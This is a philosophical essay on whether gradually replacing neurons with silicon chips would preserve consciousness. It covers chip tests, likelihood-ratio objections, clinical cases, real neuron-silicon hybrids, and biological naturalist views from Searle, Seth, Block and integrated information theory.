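Udell and Schwitzgebel raise a problem for the chip test. They call the original subject r₀, the subject with an all-silicon brain rₙ, and those in between r₁, r₂ and so on. Schneider distrusts rₙ's claim to be conscious because silicon might reproduce what a conscious brain does without producing experience. But r₁, r₂ and the other intermediate subjects also rely on silicon when they judge their own experience, so anyone who distrusts rₙ needs a reason to trust them, especially those near the end of the series.

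Schneider discusses a "sham qualia chip", a device that falsely signals to the rest of the brain that it is conscious. She argues that building one would take a large, deliberate effort to fool people, and that everyone would know about it. Udell and Schwitzgebel describe how engineers could build one without intending to deceive anyone. In their example, a person judges whether they feel thirsty using an introspection module, which sends a query to another brain region and receives a reply. Engineers trying to reproduce that region's function replace it with a chip that sends the same signals. The module receives its usual reply, and the person concludes that they still feel thirsty. If silicon cannot support thirst, the engineers have built a sham chip. Real introspection is surely more complicated, but more complicated mechanisms would also rely on signals that a chip could reproduce.

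The test is open to doubt under either of two views of introspection. Some philosophers think that a genuine introspective judgement contains the experience it is about, and so cannot be wrong about it. A doubter who accepts this view will wonder whether the subjects in the series are introspecting at all, or only producing the same words by another process. Others think introspection is a fallible way of gathering information, and a doubter who agrees with them will wonder whether it still works in these subjects. Replacing neurons gradually does not remove the doubt, since people can slide into an error that they would notice if it came all at once. It would help if experience were sure to fade early in the series, while the subject was still mostly biological, but Udell and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to expect this.

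They call this an audience problem. People who believe a silicon brain would be conscious don't need the test, and most who doubt it should not accept the result. They think the test could still be useful to people with narrower doubts. For example, a supporter of integrated information theory might use it to check whether chips preserve the intermediate level of organization that is important in the theory.

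### Making the objection exact

Probability makes it clear how little the subject's report can contribute. Let N be the report "nothing changed". Let S be the hypothesis that the subject has the same experience as before, and L the hypothesis that they have lost some or all of it. Then

odds of S after the report = odds of S before it × P(N | S) / P(N | L).

The final fraction is the likelihood ratio. If a chip preserves function perfectly, it sends the remaining neurons the same signals whether or not it supports experience. Those neurons control the same muscles and produce the same speech. The subject is therefore equally likely to report N in both cases. The probability need not be 1, because people sometimes imagine changes after an operation. If it is 0.97, the likelihood ratio is

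0.97 / 0.97 = 1

and the odds do not move. Somebody who thought S three times less likely than L before the operation should think so afterwards.

Collecting more reports from the subject does not help, because each report is equally likely whether or not the chip preserves experience. Asking better questions, listening for hesitations in the subject's voice or recording from the remaining neurons does not help either, because a perfect replacement would not change any of the results. An instrument could detect that the chip is made of silicon, but this would not show whether silicon matters to experience, which the test was supposed to find out.

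*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reviews research that assesses tests for consciousness the way doctors assess medical tests. A test has high sensitivity if it usually detects consciousness where it exists, and high specificity if it rarely gives a positive result where consciousness is absent. Even a weak test can justify a change of opinion. But sensitivity and specificity depend on the population, and a test that works in people may work badly in very different subjects. The chip test relies on introspection, and everything we know about how reliable introspection is comes from people with fully biological brains. If a perfect chip guarantees that the subject will say "nothing changed", the test has 100 percent sensitivity but zero specificity.

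The subject's report is uninformative if the replacement is perfect. If it is imperfect, the subject is no longer a functional isomorph of the original person, and a reported loss may come from the missing function. People with cochlear and retinal implants already report large differences, which both sides can attribute to the crudeness of the devices.

Even a nearly perfect chip would not by itself make the subject's report a reliable test for loss of experience. The report is informative only if a subject who has lost experience is less likely to say "nothing changed" than one who has not. This requires the loss to be accompanied by a difference in the signals leaving the chip. The test therefore detects the difference in signals, and it detects a loss of experience only if the two always occur together.

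Suppose a subject with a visual chip could name every colour and avoid every obstacle but insisted that they saw nothing. A person with a working visual cortex would not say this, so the chip must have failed to send whatever signals normally lead people to say that they see. A defender of organizational invariance would therefore ask for a better chip rather than conclude that silicon can't support sight.

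### Replies

Schneider can answer that the second half of the dilemma misses her purpose, which is to test the chips that engineers actually build. She thinks it is probably a mistake to assume that brain chips will be functional isomorphs. In her view, the test could still reveal which designs disrupt experience along with function. This reply is fair, but it means that her test does not test Chalmers's principle.

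She could add that successful engineering would be evidence against the view that consciousness needs living tissue. The likelihood ratio is 1 only if we assume that the chip preserves function. Some people who hold that view also think that consciousness contributes to behaviour, so they should expect silicon substitutes to keep failing. If they give engineers a 20 percent chance of producing a subject who behaves and reports normally, while their opponents give 80 percent, success would multiply the odds in the opponents' favour by four. It would not persuade people who already expected silicon to imitate a conscious brain without being conscious, and their worry is the one that motivates Schneider's test.

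Watanabe (2024), in *Creating Conscious Machines*, argues that we should test a machine for consciousness by connecting it to our own brains and "seeing for ourselves". The test relies on the subject's remaining living hemisphere, which is connected to an artificial one. Because everyone agrees that living brain tissue can support experience, this subject seems a more reliable witness than one whose brain is entirely silicon. But the living hemisphere receives information about the artificial one only through the signals that cross between them. If the artificial hemisphere sends the same signals a living one would, the living hemisphere will report a unified visual field whether or not the machine is conscious.

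In 2014 Watanabe suggested a way round this problem. He argued that the subject should sometimes be able to distinguish two objects in the machine's visual field by experience, even though the signals crossing the interface contain no information that distinguishes them. He acknowledged that this would violate the known laws of physics, and suggested that something similar happens in ordinary brains.

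The trouble is that the subject could not tell anybody about it. Suppose the machine sees either a circle or a square, but the interface transmits only that some shape is present. If the living hemisphere controls speech, then

I(shape; answer) ≤ I(shape; signals across the interface) = 0

where I stands for information, as in the Braille example. The subject can only guess which shape it is. If they kept getting it right, most scientists would look for a leak in the equipment. Giving the artificial hemisphere control of speech or of a hand would let it answer, but then the experimenters would be relying on a machine's testimony again.

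Some people will feel that this leaves out the most important evidence, because if Watanabe connected himself to the machine and saw the other half of the room, he would surely know that he was seeing it. Philosophers who think that introspective judgements contain the experience they are about can agree that he would have evidence an unconscious counterpart lacked, even though both said the same words. But he couldn't pass this evidence on to anyone else, and the counterpart would be just as confident. The test might therefore give knowledge to the person who took it without settling the question for science.

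Chalmers assumes that Joe, the half-silicon person, would call his experience vivid even if it had faded, and argues only that such a massive error is implausible. His argument does not use Joe's words as evidence, so their likelihood ratio of 1 is no objection to it. He compares the thought experiment to Schrödinger's cat, which does not prove any interpretation of quantum mechanics but shows what supporters of each must accept.

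The reply works, but it also limits what a real operation could add. If surgeons created Joe, they would show that such a person can exist, but philosophers would still disagree about him as they did before. The argument would still depend on how implausible it is that someone could be massively wrong about their own experience. People who lose part of their experience without realizing it provide some evidence on this question.

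### Losing experience without noticing

People with Anton's syndrome are blind but deny it. The condition is rare and usually follows strokes that damage the visual cortex on both sides of the brain. Patients may describe a room that looks nothing like the one they are in, or walk into furniture and blame poor lighting. They seem to show that a person can lose an entire sense and still believe it works.

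Blind patients who believe they can see may not be wrong about their experience. Some may have vivid mental images and mistake them for sight, in which case they do have the experience but are wrong about its source. Chalmers writes only that such patients "likely" have no visual experience.

Chalmers sets these patients aside because their reasoning is damaged. Someone who walks into a table and still claims to see it is ignoring obvious evidence, and once the processes that form beliefs break down, a person might believe almost anything. Joe, by contrast, reasons well and shows no tendency to invent explanations.

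Joe also differs from patients with Anton's syndrome in a way that doesn't depend on what counts as rational. Those patients fail simple tests of vision, so other people can discover their error, whereas Joe would pass every test that the original person could pass. He differs in the same way from people who overlook smaller gaps in their experience.

| Case | What the person may fail to notice | What a test reveals |
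|---|---|---|
| Anton's syndrome | Blindness | They cannot identify or avoid objects |
| Damage to the visual cortex on one side | The loss of half the visual field | They miss objects on that side |
| Split brain | That the speaking hemisphere has lost half the scene | They cannot name pictures on the left |
| The normal blind spot | A gap in what each eye sees | A small object disappears in the gap |
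| Change blindness | A large change in a scene after a brief interruption | They cannot say what changed |
| Joe | That his experience has faded | Nothing |

Damaged reasoning cannot explain every case in which people fail to notice that information is missing. Split-brain patients rarely complain that half their visual field is missing, and many reason normally. Everybody has a blind spot in each eye where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but most people do not notice it until they read about it. The brain needs a separate mechanism to detect missing information.

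This weakens Schneider's assumption that a subject would probably notice a missing part of the visual field. Suppose 95 percent of subjects with intact experience report no change, as do 30 percent of those who have lost some experience. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2. Starting from even odds, a report of no change would raise the probability that experience is intact to 76 percent. If the chip is imperfect, the experimenters could also test vision directly, as an optician does, which would reveal the missing function even if the subject overlooked it.

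These cases threaten Chalmers's argument less. People who reason normally are mostly wrong about the edge of vision, something outside their attention, or a gap that they accept once someone demonstrates it, whereas Joe is wrong about a headache and a bright uniform that he is attending to, and no demonstration could correct him.

Blindsight is in some ways the reverse of Anton's syndrome. After damage to the visual cortex, some people say that they see nothing in part of their visual field but can point to objects there when asked to guess. A University of Reading thesis by Fletcher discusses several conditions of this kind, in which people can still detect or distinguish things that they don't consciously recognize. These conditions support the idea that function can continue without experience less than they first seem to, because the surviving abilities are usually much weaker than normal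 ones. The patients also say that they don't see, which is the change in function that matters here.

Clinical evidence is unlikely ever to include a real case like Joe's, in which a patient loses experience while every function stays the same. Doctors identify a loss of experience because the patient reports it or fails a test, and each of these is a change in function. A patient like Joe would make no complaint and pass every examination, so doctors would not detect the loss.

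## How close the working systems come to the thought experiment

No working system meets all six conditions for a real case of gradual replacement. The table compares the main ones, including the hybrid in Jung, Brauer and Abbas's *Real-time interaction between a neuromorphic electronic circuit and the spinal cord*. They connected the isolated nervous system of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, to a chip that imitates the spinal circuit that produces its rhythmic movement. When signals ran in both directions, the cord and the chip settled into stable, lasting oscillations. The living cord was still producing a rhythm, so the chip added to the cord instead of replacing part of it.

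| System | Match | Two-way coupling | Removal | Repetition | Report | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster pacemaker with an electronic neuron | Partial | Yes | Yes, one cell | No | No | Partial |
| Leech heart neuron with a silicon partner | Partial | Yes | Partial | No | No | Partial |
| Lamprey spinal cord with a chip | Partial | Yes | No | No | No | Partial |
| Equations fitted to rat neurons | Partial | No | No | No | No | No |
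| Dopamine-releasing device beside living cells | Poor | Yes | No | No | No | Partial |
| Divided culture with an artificial network | Poor | Yes | Partial | No | No | No |
| Rats with a suppressed hippocampal connection | Partial | Yes | Partial | No | No | Partial |
| Epilepsy patients with a memory device | Poor | Partial | No | No | Partial | Partial |
| Cochlear and retinal implants | Poor | No | Mostly | No | Yes | No |

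"Poor" means that the device does the original's job much more coarsely or is designed to produce a different result. The memory device, for example, is designed to help the patient remember successfully, regardless of what the patient's own cells would have done.

In four of these systems, an artificial part took over at least some of the work of living tissue and exchanged signals with the tissue that remained. These systems involved a lobster's ganglion, leech neurons, a cell culture and rats, none of which can describe an experience. The human subjects can describe their experiences, but they either kept the original tissue, as the epilepsy patients did, or have implants that do the lost cells' work crudely and send signals mostly one way.

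Successes in different rows can't be added together, so good coupling in a lobster does not make up for poor coupling in a patient. A person's report is evidence about a replacement only if that person has the replacement and it matches the original.

### Why the gaps fall where they do

The pattern has practical causes. To replace a neuron, researchers need to know what it does and what it connects to, and they know this best for small circuits whose individual cells they can identify from one animal to the next. Surgeons cannot remove healthy tissue from a person just to test a chip. They can add a device to working tissue without removing any of it, or install one where disease has already destroyed the cells.

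When disease has destroyed the cells, it is also harder to match a replacement to them, because they are gone before anyone can measure them. Nobody recorded the hair cells of today's cochlear implant users while those cells still worked. The memory researchers could fit a model to each patient's own spikes only because the hippocampus was still active.

Epilepsy surgery might avoid this conflict. Surgeons already remove brain tissue from some patients, and a team could record the tissue's activity beforehand and build a substitute. But surgeons usually remove the tissue because seizures start there, so a faithful copy might start them too.

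### The scale of a full series

The lobster's pyloric circuit has fourteen neurons, and the San Diego team replaced one of them. A human brain has about 86 billion. At one replacement a second, the full series would take

86,000,000,000 ÷ 31,557,600 seconds per year ≈ 2,700 years.

At the same pace, replacing the whole pyloric circuit would take fourteen seconds. Replacing every neuron in a human brain within ten years would require about 270 replacements a second. Even Chalmers's switch, which needs an artificial copy of up to a tenth of the brain, could require 8.6 billion artificial neurons.

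These figures leave out the connections between neurons. The electronic neuron in the lobster experiment interacted with only two living cells. If each human neuron has 1,000 synapses and each connection takes a second, the full series of replacements would take 2.7 million years.

Chalmers thinks such obstacles do not matter. Even if silicon parts were too big to fit in the skull, he argues, gradual replacement would surely be possible between some other pairs of systems, and it would be arbitrary to hold that organizational invariance applied only to those systems. This is a reasonable defence of the principle, but it does not help anyone who hopes to learn something from actually carrying out a replacement.

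A long series of replacements also makes it harder to say what "no change" means, because people change over ten years whether or not anyone replaces their neurons. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, points out that the proper comparison is between a history in which the biological neurons stay in place and one in which they are replaced. Only one of these histories would happen in a real operation.

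Scale also makes the match condition stricter. Suppose that in one millisecond out of every million, an artificial neuron does something its original never would have done. One such neuron would make an error about every 17 minutes, but 86 billion would together make 86 million errors a second. A brain might tolerate these errors as it tolerates its own noise, but an experiment on one cell cannot show that it would.

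### What neurons do besides spiking

These calculations assume that, with enough engineering effort, a silicon part could closely match a neuron. Cao (2022) doubts this in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*. Many philosophers hold that mental states are multiply realizable, meaning that systems made of very different materials can have the same mental states. Cao objects that a function limits which materials can perform it, and that a brain's functions are much more demanding than the simple, single-purpose functions in philosophers' usual examples.

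In a brain, the processes that carry information overlap with those that keep cells alive. For example, the molecule ATP supplies cells with energy, but neurons and glia also use it as a signal. Nitric oxide passes through membranes and acts inside nearby cells without a synapse. Some dendrites produce local spikes that release transmitter but have little or no effect on the cell body, so an electrode there could miss them. Cao also counts a neuron's changes to its own state as part of its output, because they affect how it responds later.

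She gives colour as an example. A brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, but probably no set of green materials could do everything brain tissue does, so the laws of nature rule out a green functional copy. Similarly, silicon could fail because no arrangement of it can do all that the carbon compounds in a neuron do, even if carbon has no special connection with consciousness.

Cao's argument is compatible with organizational invariance because it concerns which materials can have a brain's organization. The neuroscientist Anil Seth's argument from metabolism instead concerns what consciousness itself requires. But if Cao is right, no series of replacements leads from a person to a silicon isomorph, so Joe could not exist halfway through one.

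### Similarity as a matter of degree

Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who credits Cao with changing his mind, goes further and argues that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate does not make sense. Whether two devices do the same thing depends on how finely we describe them. If both fire when stimulated but one fires a millisecond later, they match under a coarse description but not under a fine one. With ordinary software we ignore such differences, so a word processor counts as the same program on a fast computer and a slow one. But in a brain, some aspects of timing clearly matter, including whether two processes happen together. Godfrey-Smith concludes that a partly silicon brain could resemble the original only to some degree, and that small differences would accumulate as the replacements continued.

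In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith traces these differences to the way cells work. At the scale of nanometres, water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and a cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Living networks also change slightly every time they operate, whereas engineers design computers to avoid such changes unless a program calls for them. The dancing qualia argument requires a seamless switch between a brain and a silicon backup. He therefore thinks this is impossible, because at some level of detail the person's thinking and behaviour would suddenly change.

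When Godfrey-Smith presented the argument in a talk, Chalmers replied that neurons are noisy. A neuron's response to a given input varies, so an artificial part only needs to respond within the range the neuron might have produced. Chalmers wrote that for duplicating our cognitive abilities, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing." Godfrey-Smith answers that this comparison covers only a single operation, and that neurons also change as a result of their own activity, so the differences compound over time.

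The San Diego electronic neurons support Chalmers on one point. According to calculations by Pinto and colleagues, a tiny difference between two copies of the three-variable neuron grows roughly in proportion to e^(0.010t), where t is time in the model's own units. The difference therefore becomes ten times larger in

ln 10 / 0.010 ≈ 230 units.

That is about half the time constant of the slow current that ends each burst. It would therefore be unreasonable to expect a silicon part to match a neuron more closely than the neuron's own exact copy could.

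A fair standard would require the artificial part to match the neuron's range of responses and the way that range changes with experience. If it did, differences between the two need not compound, because anything the part did would be something the neuron might have done after the same inputs. Existing electronic neurons do not meet this standard because their constants are fixed. Godfrey-Smith's objection is therefore strong against them, but weaker against a hypothetical device that changes as a neuron does.

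The fading qualia argument may not need a perfect functional match. Joe is strange because he says his head is throbbing when he has only a mild twinge, and he would be almost as strange if he said it a few milliseconds late. A large loss of experience would be out of proportion to such small functional differences. If the differences become large, Joe will start to behave differently, and it isn't puzzling for a person's experience and behaviour to change together.

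Godfrey-Smith expects behaviour to change more and more along the series because of internal differences that could also affect experience. But his examples are a process that takes a millisecond longer and an arm that rises a millimetre higher. To explain a loss of experience, he needs much larger internal differences than these examples suggest, and a reason to think that Joe's judgements would not change along with them.

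### The problem of speed

*It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* (Parra, 2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post, gives another argument against a perfect stand-in for a neuron. Parra once relied on the idea of such neurons as a reason to care about digital consciousness, but no longer finds it convincing. He considers two ways to defend it: ignoring the extra complexity of real neurons or copying it.

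Parra objects both to leaving the electric field around neurons out of an artificial neuron and to copying it with a computer. He cites ephaptic coupling, in which the field affects other neurons without a synapse, so anyone who leaves it out has to show that it does not matter. Parra also argues that physical fields can act almost instantly, while a computer needs time to calculate their effects. A self-driving car that takes seconds to recognize a pedestrian is not equivalent to one that takes milliseconds. Slowing down an entire simulation would preserve the relative timing of events, but Parra thinks that with enough detail even some simple systems would take longer than the age of the universe to simulate.

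In gradual replacement, the simulation can't run slowly, because the chip has to keep up with the living neurons around it. Existing hybrids have equipment fast enough for the simplified neurons they run, but simulating molecules takes far more computing. Cao notes that simulating even two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount.

Other parts of Parra's case are weaker. He argues that quantum mechanics underlies everything in the brain, so any account of functional equivalence must include it. But quantum mechanics also underlies a pocket calculator, and a calculator with different components can do the same sums. He also writes that only a laser beam can reproduce the full causal behaviour of a laser beam. That may be true, but a replacement part only has to reproduce the effects that matter to the rest of the system. In a footnote, Parra imagines someone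 who refuses a laser pointer because a stick points well enough, and he suggests that pointing may never have been what mattered. The two sides likewise disagree about which of a neuron's effects matter.

### Finer copies and living copies

Functionalists can accept most of these facts about neurons and ask for a more detailed copy. If electric fields matter, the chip must respond to and produce them, and if nitric oxide matters, the chip must detect and release that too. The complaint about spikes then becomes, in the words of *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, "merely a constraint on which algorithms might realize" consciousness. Mitchell Porter, who rejects purely physical accounts of consciousness, similarly argues in a comment on Parra's post that the hidden complexity of neurons only means that a simulation must be a little more detailed than people used to think.

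Parra replies that the argument relies heavily on the phrase "a little more". He adds that if consciousness is a physical substrate, an emulation that omits the substrate's finer details is not that substrate and so is not conscious. But functionalists deny that consciousness is a substrate, so this reply will not persuade them. The reply depends on a theory like the one Parra favours, in which the fundamental fields of physics are fields of experience.

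*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* argues that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must identify a relevant structure that the simulation lacks. Cao and Parra name many things that a simple chip lacks, but neither side yet has a way to show which of them are relevant to consciousness.

The counter-reply is that every addition makes the chip more like a cell. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, conclude that matching a neuron's inputs and outputs precisely enough "probably requires another biological neuron." They illustrate the general principle with a corkscrew, which can be made from many materials, but the more exactly we specify it, the fewer will work. Cao similarly observes that very fine-grained functionalism leads towards the view that only biological systems have minds.

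If only a living cell can replace a neuron, the replacement series begins and ends with a living brain. The series would then resemble the step in Zuboff's story where an attendant exchanges a worn-out neuron for a fresh one, and it could not test whether silicon supports experience. Functionalists could keep their principle, but they could no longer use the series to apply it to silicon, which was the application that made it interesting.

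The counter-reply is plausible, but nobody has proved it. Neurons do many things, but it does not follow that a replacement must do them all, or that only a cell could. Engineers have built artificial parts that detect sodium, release dopamine or change with use, though no single part does everything a neuron does. Pober and Schwitzgebel also stress that even if silicon cannot copy a human brain, it might support a different kind of consciousness.

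### How much detail a rhythm needs

Philosophers have mostly argued about how much detail an artificial neuron must reproduce by listing what neurons do. The hybrid experiments provide another kind of evidence, because researchers left out most of these functions and observed what happened. The electronic neuron that replaced the lobster's AB cell did not use ATP, produce nitric oxide or switch genes on and off, but the rhythm still returned.

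The electronic neuron also exchanged only electric current with the PD cells. Natural electrical synapses are channels called gap junctions, and the philosopher Ned Block, whom Godfrey-Smith quotes, points out that many types of molecule can pass through them. The circuit did not need these molecules from AB to burst regularly, at least for as long as the experiment lasted.

Three equations were enough to model AB's part in the rhythm, but Pinto and colleagues added the fourth because earlier modelling had shown that fully reproducing an isolated neuron's irregular activity required a very slow process. They conclude that the right level of complexity "depends on the neural function one wishes to represent."

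Even in one simple circuit, some details matter much more than others. Pinto and colleagues connected two electronic neurons so that each inhibited the other, then varied the strength of the connections, measured as maximum conductance in nanosiemens (nS).

- At about 20 nS, the neurons took turns bursting in a regular rhythm.
- From 25 to 50 nS, their activity was chaotic.
- From 50 to 150 nS, it was regular again.
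- Above 150 nS, it was chaotic once more.

Near 20 nS, a 25% error in the strength of the connections could destroy the rhythm, while between 50 and 150 nS the strength could almost triple without doing so. Whether a small mismatch matters therefore depends on how strong the connections are, and neither critics nor engineers can assume the answer in advance.

Cao can accept these results, because a rhythm in a dish is a narrow ability. She is agnostic, and sometimes optimistic, about reproducing very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's properties matter to them. Her doubts are about reproducing the whole range of things a brain does in everyday life.

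She also notes that neurons in some cultures develop unusual combinations of receptors, and that neurons in slices are much more likely to oscillate in ways that are rare in a living animal. An artificial neuron fitted to a cell in a slice might therefore copy behaviour that the cell would not show in an intact brain. This concern applies to the equations fitted to rat neurons, however well they predict the recordings.

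Cao discusses a more hopeful view from the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta. Living matter is always changing but can maintain stable patterns, much as a tornado keeps its spiral shape while air moves through it. The patterns that matter to a brain's function may be visible only at a level between single molecules and the whole organ. The lobster neurons seem to have such a level, since a few combined quantities account for their voltage. Cao is less confident that similar descriptions exist for the brain functions that make up a mind.

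Engineers could find out how much detail an artificial neuron needs by adding it step by step until the function they wanted returned. In the lobster circuit, they could tell they had added enough when the rhythm came back. Experience has no comparable sign, because if a subject's reports returned to normal at some level of detail, this would show only that the device was detailed enough to support the reports.

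## What mixed systems mean for views that tie consciousness to biology

Biological naturalism is a family of views on which consciousness depends on biological properties that a functional copy in another material may lack. Its defenders doubt that a silicon brain would be conscious, but they disagree about what it would be missing. John Searle thinks it would lack the brain's causal powers, and Anil Seth thinks it would lack life. Ned Block suggests that it might lack the way neurons combine electrical and chemical signals. Supporters of integrated information theory also deny that ordinary computers are conscious, but their reasons have nothing to do with biology. A hybrid of neurons and silicon may therefore be a problem for one of these views but not for another.

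### Searle and causal powers

Searle (1992), in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, imagines a patient who is going blind because their brain is deteriorating. Doctors put silicon chips into the visual cortex, and sight returns. As the deterioration spreads they add more chips, until no neurons remain. Searle describes three possible outcomes:

- Experience and behaviour both continue as before, because the chips duplicate the brain's power to produce each of them.
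- Experience shrinks to nothing while behaviour stays the same.
- Experience continues but behaviour fails, until the patient is completely paralysed and the doctors conclude that there is no mind left.

The last outcome resembles Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can leave people paralysed but fully conscious. Searle uses the three outcomes to argue that a brain's capacity to cause consciousness is distinct from its capacity to cause behaviour. He does not expect the first outcome, because he finds it "empirically absurd" to suppose silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons, but he presents this as a factual claim that evidence could overturn. He had been more open two years earlier in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, where he wrote that, for all anyone knew, a thinking machine could be made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes.

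The best support for Searle's view is the difference between simulating a process and duplicating it. In an interview with Almond (2009), he pointed out that a computer could simulate the digestion of a pizza down to the last molecule, but nobody would expect it to digest a real one. He thinks a simulated brain would likewise not produce consciousness.

The lobster's electronic neuron is more than a simulation in this sense, because it sends real current into living cells and changes the timing of their firing. It therefore has some of the causal powers of the neuron it replaced. Searle can accept this, because he never claimed that those powers produce experience. But he cannot say which powers do. He describes the relevant features of the brain as specific but "largely unknown", and until somebody identifies them, no experiment can show whether an artificial neuron has them.

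He suggests that they may belong to particular regions, perhaps including the reticular formation, a network in the brain stem. If so, where the silicon is in a brain would matter more than how much of it there is. A patient could remain conscious after chips replaced a large part of the cortex, but lose consciousness after chips replaced a small part of the brain stem.

### Seth and living cells

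Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, offers a reason why life might matter for consciousness. He starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Seth holds that these predictions make up what we experience. Some are about the outside world, and others are about the state of the body, which the brain uses to keep quantities such as heart rate within safe limits. This could explain why emotions feel good or bad, since they would reflect how well the body is doing. If Seth is right, experience developed as part of how organisms keep themselves alive.

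That work goes on inside every cell. Unlike a car factory, which makes cars but not itself, a cell continually rebuilds its own parts and maintains a boundary with its surroundings, a process called autopoiesis. Seth argues that what living things are cannot be cleanly separated from what they do, in the way that a computer's hardware can be separated from its software. On this view, we cannot assume that the processes behind consciousness could run in another material.

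Seth distinguishes a weak and a strong version of this view. In the weak version, consciousness requires certain functions, such as continuous electric fields or very precise timing, that perhaps only living systems can perform. In the strong version, living material is part of what consciousness is, just as real food is part of digestion. Seth leans towards the strong version, though he says his case could be "wrong altogether". He also allows that living things don't have to contain carbon.

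Seth thinks the replacement argument fails at the start. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he gives the example of neurons that apparently fire partly to clear away waste from their own metabolism, a finding by the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels. He says that a perfect silicon substitute would need a silicon metabolism too, and that silicon is unsuited to this.

The example does not show that a substitute needs a metabolism, because the neuron's neighbours receive its spikes whatever causes them. A chip would have to estimate how much waste the neuron would have built up and fire accordingly, which adds another slow variable to its equations, but it would not have to produce any waste. Seth can reply that the estimate would never be exact, but then the dispute is about how close the match must be. In the strong version, even an exact match would not be enough, because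 the chip still wouldn't be alive.

Seth adds that the person in the series need not notice a loss, because experience can change without the person experiencing the change. Chalmers has considered that possibility and finds it incredible, so defending it requires a further argument.

### Block and electrochemical signals

Block distinguishes a part's role, the job it does, from its realizer, the mechanism that does the job. Gears, relays and transistors can all realize addition. Many functionalists think only the role matters to consciousness, but Block thinks the realizer might matter too. He told the physicist Sean Carroll in January 2026 that he does not care about the material itself. Neurons that used different ions, or even some form of silicon, might be conscious if they worked in a similar way.

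Block's main candidate for a mechanism that matters for consciousness is electrochemical signalling, the alternation between electrical signals inside neurons and chemical ones at most synapses. He notes that comb jellies, jellyfish-like animals from an early branch of the animal family tree, seem to have an almost entirely electrical nervous system at one stage of life, and that they did not give rise to more complex animals. This is weak evidence, because comb jellies are still thriving and a mechanism could help complex bodies evolve without having anything to do with experience. Block himself calls the idea speculation.

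*Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post on an article Block published in 2025, argues more generally that a functionalist can treat any mechanism as one more role for a replacement to fill, since every mechanism performs some smaller job of its own. Block must then explain why the roles that matter to consciousness stop at a particular level. The post also reports that Block admits some purely electrical synapses can inhibit cells, which weakens one reason for thinking chemical synapses are special.

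Block's suggestion that consciousness may depend on electrochemical signalling limits what the lobster experiment can show. The experiment was the most complete replacement so far, but the electronic neuron took over AB's electrical synapses, where chemical signalling mattered least. The artificial neuron that senses and releases dopamine is more relevant because it has something like the mechanism Block has in mind, although it isn't alive. A requirement for electrochemical signalling would therefore rule out some artificial devices but not others.

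It would also give an unexpected picture of a half-replaced brain. In Chalmers's version, chips communicate chemically with neurons but digitally with one another. If engineers replace a fraction *p* of the neurons at random, both sides of a connection are silicon in about *p*² of cases, so the share of chemical synapses that still use chemicals is

1 − p².

If neurons are replaced at random, 75 percent of connections still have a biological neuron on at least one end when half the neurons are gone, and 19 percent do when nine-tenths are gone. Replacing one region at a time would give different figures, because chips would mostly connect to other chips. Anyone who ties experience to chemical signalling would have to consider the pattern of replacement as well as the number of chips.

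### Integrated information theory and physical structure

According to integrated information theory, an experience is identical to the cause-and-effect structure of a physical system. Integrated information measures roughly how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. It is zero in a network where signals only travel forwards, and above zero in a network with the right physical feedback, whatever the material. Seth observes that if the theory is right, conventional AI is not on a path to consciousness, but life has no special role either.

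The theory therefore classifies artificial neurons by their physical construction. The San Diego neuron is an analog circuit whose components act on one another as the variables in its equations do. The emulated organoid runs on a board that calculates its neurons' states, and the board's wiring may look nothing like the network it imitates. If both sent the same signals to living cells, a functionalist would have little reason to distinguish them, but a supporter of the theory would still have one.

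The theory also allows consciousness to change abruptly without any break in the laws of nature, because among overlapping systems only the one with the highest score is conscious. Suppose a hybrid brain's score falls steadily from 10 to 5 as digital parts replace neurons, while one region that is still alive would score 6 on its own. The whole brain is conscious until its score drops below 6, and after that only the region is. This boundary is principled but perhaps strange, since the person would go on talking as if nothing had happened.

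### Four systems under four views

The table applies the four views to two systems that have existed in some form, one that has not, and one that is now on sale.

| System | Causal powers | Life | Electrochemical signals | Physical causal structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster circuit with one electronic neuron | Some powers duplicated, but perhaps not the relevant ones | The cells are alive, but life does not guarantee experience | Little lost, since the replaced link was electrical | Perhaps a trace of experience, with or without the device |
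| Person with a memory implant | Conscious through their own brain | Conscious through their own brain | Conscious, with nearly all signalling intact | Conscious, with the implant probably outside the conscious system |
| Half-replaced brain | Depends on which half remains | In doubt, because much of it is not alive | Depends on how many chemical synapses remain | Depends on how the chips work |
| Machine with some living neurons | The cells might produce experience, but the program cannot | Possible, though the cells have no body to keep alive | Possible if the cells do the relevant work | Depends on feedback among the cells and with the hardware |

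The existence of these systems does not refute biological naturalism, the view that a system is conscious only if it has a certain biological property, B. A counterexample would have to be conscious and lack B. Nobody knows whether the lobster circuit is conscious. People with memory implants are conscious, but their brains still have every property that anyone has proposed for B. Nobody has built a half-replaced brain. The machines with living neurons may have B without being conscious, which the view permits.

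Real hybrids weaken some versions, particularly those that rely on what silicon cannot do. If consciousness depends on functions that only living cells can perform, every function that engineers reproduce makes the view slightly less plausible. Artificial parts have already restored a rhythm, tracked changes in a living partner and released dopamine. Seth can correctly answer that none of them is a perfect neuron, but a prediction of permanent failure would be more informative if it came with a list of functions that no artificial part will ever perform. No engineering success short of creating life would count against the strong version, but the success or failure of replacement parts cannot support it either.

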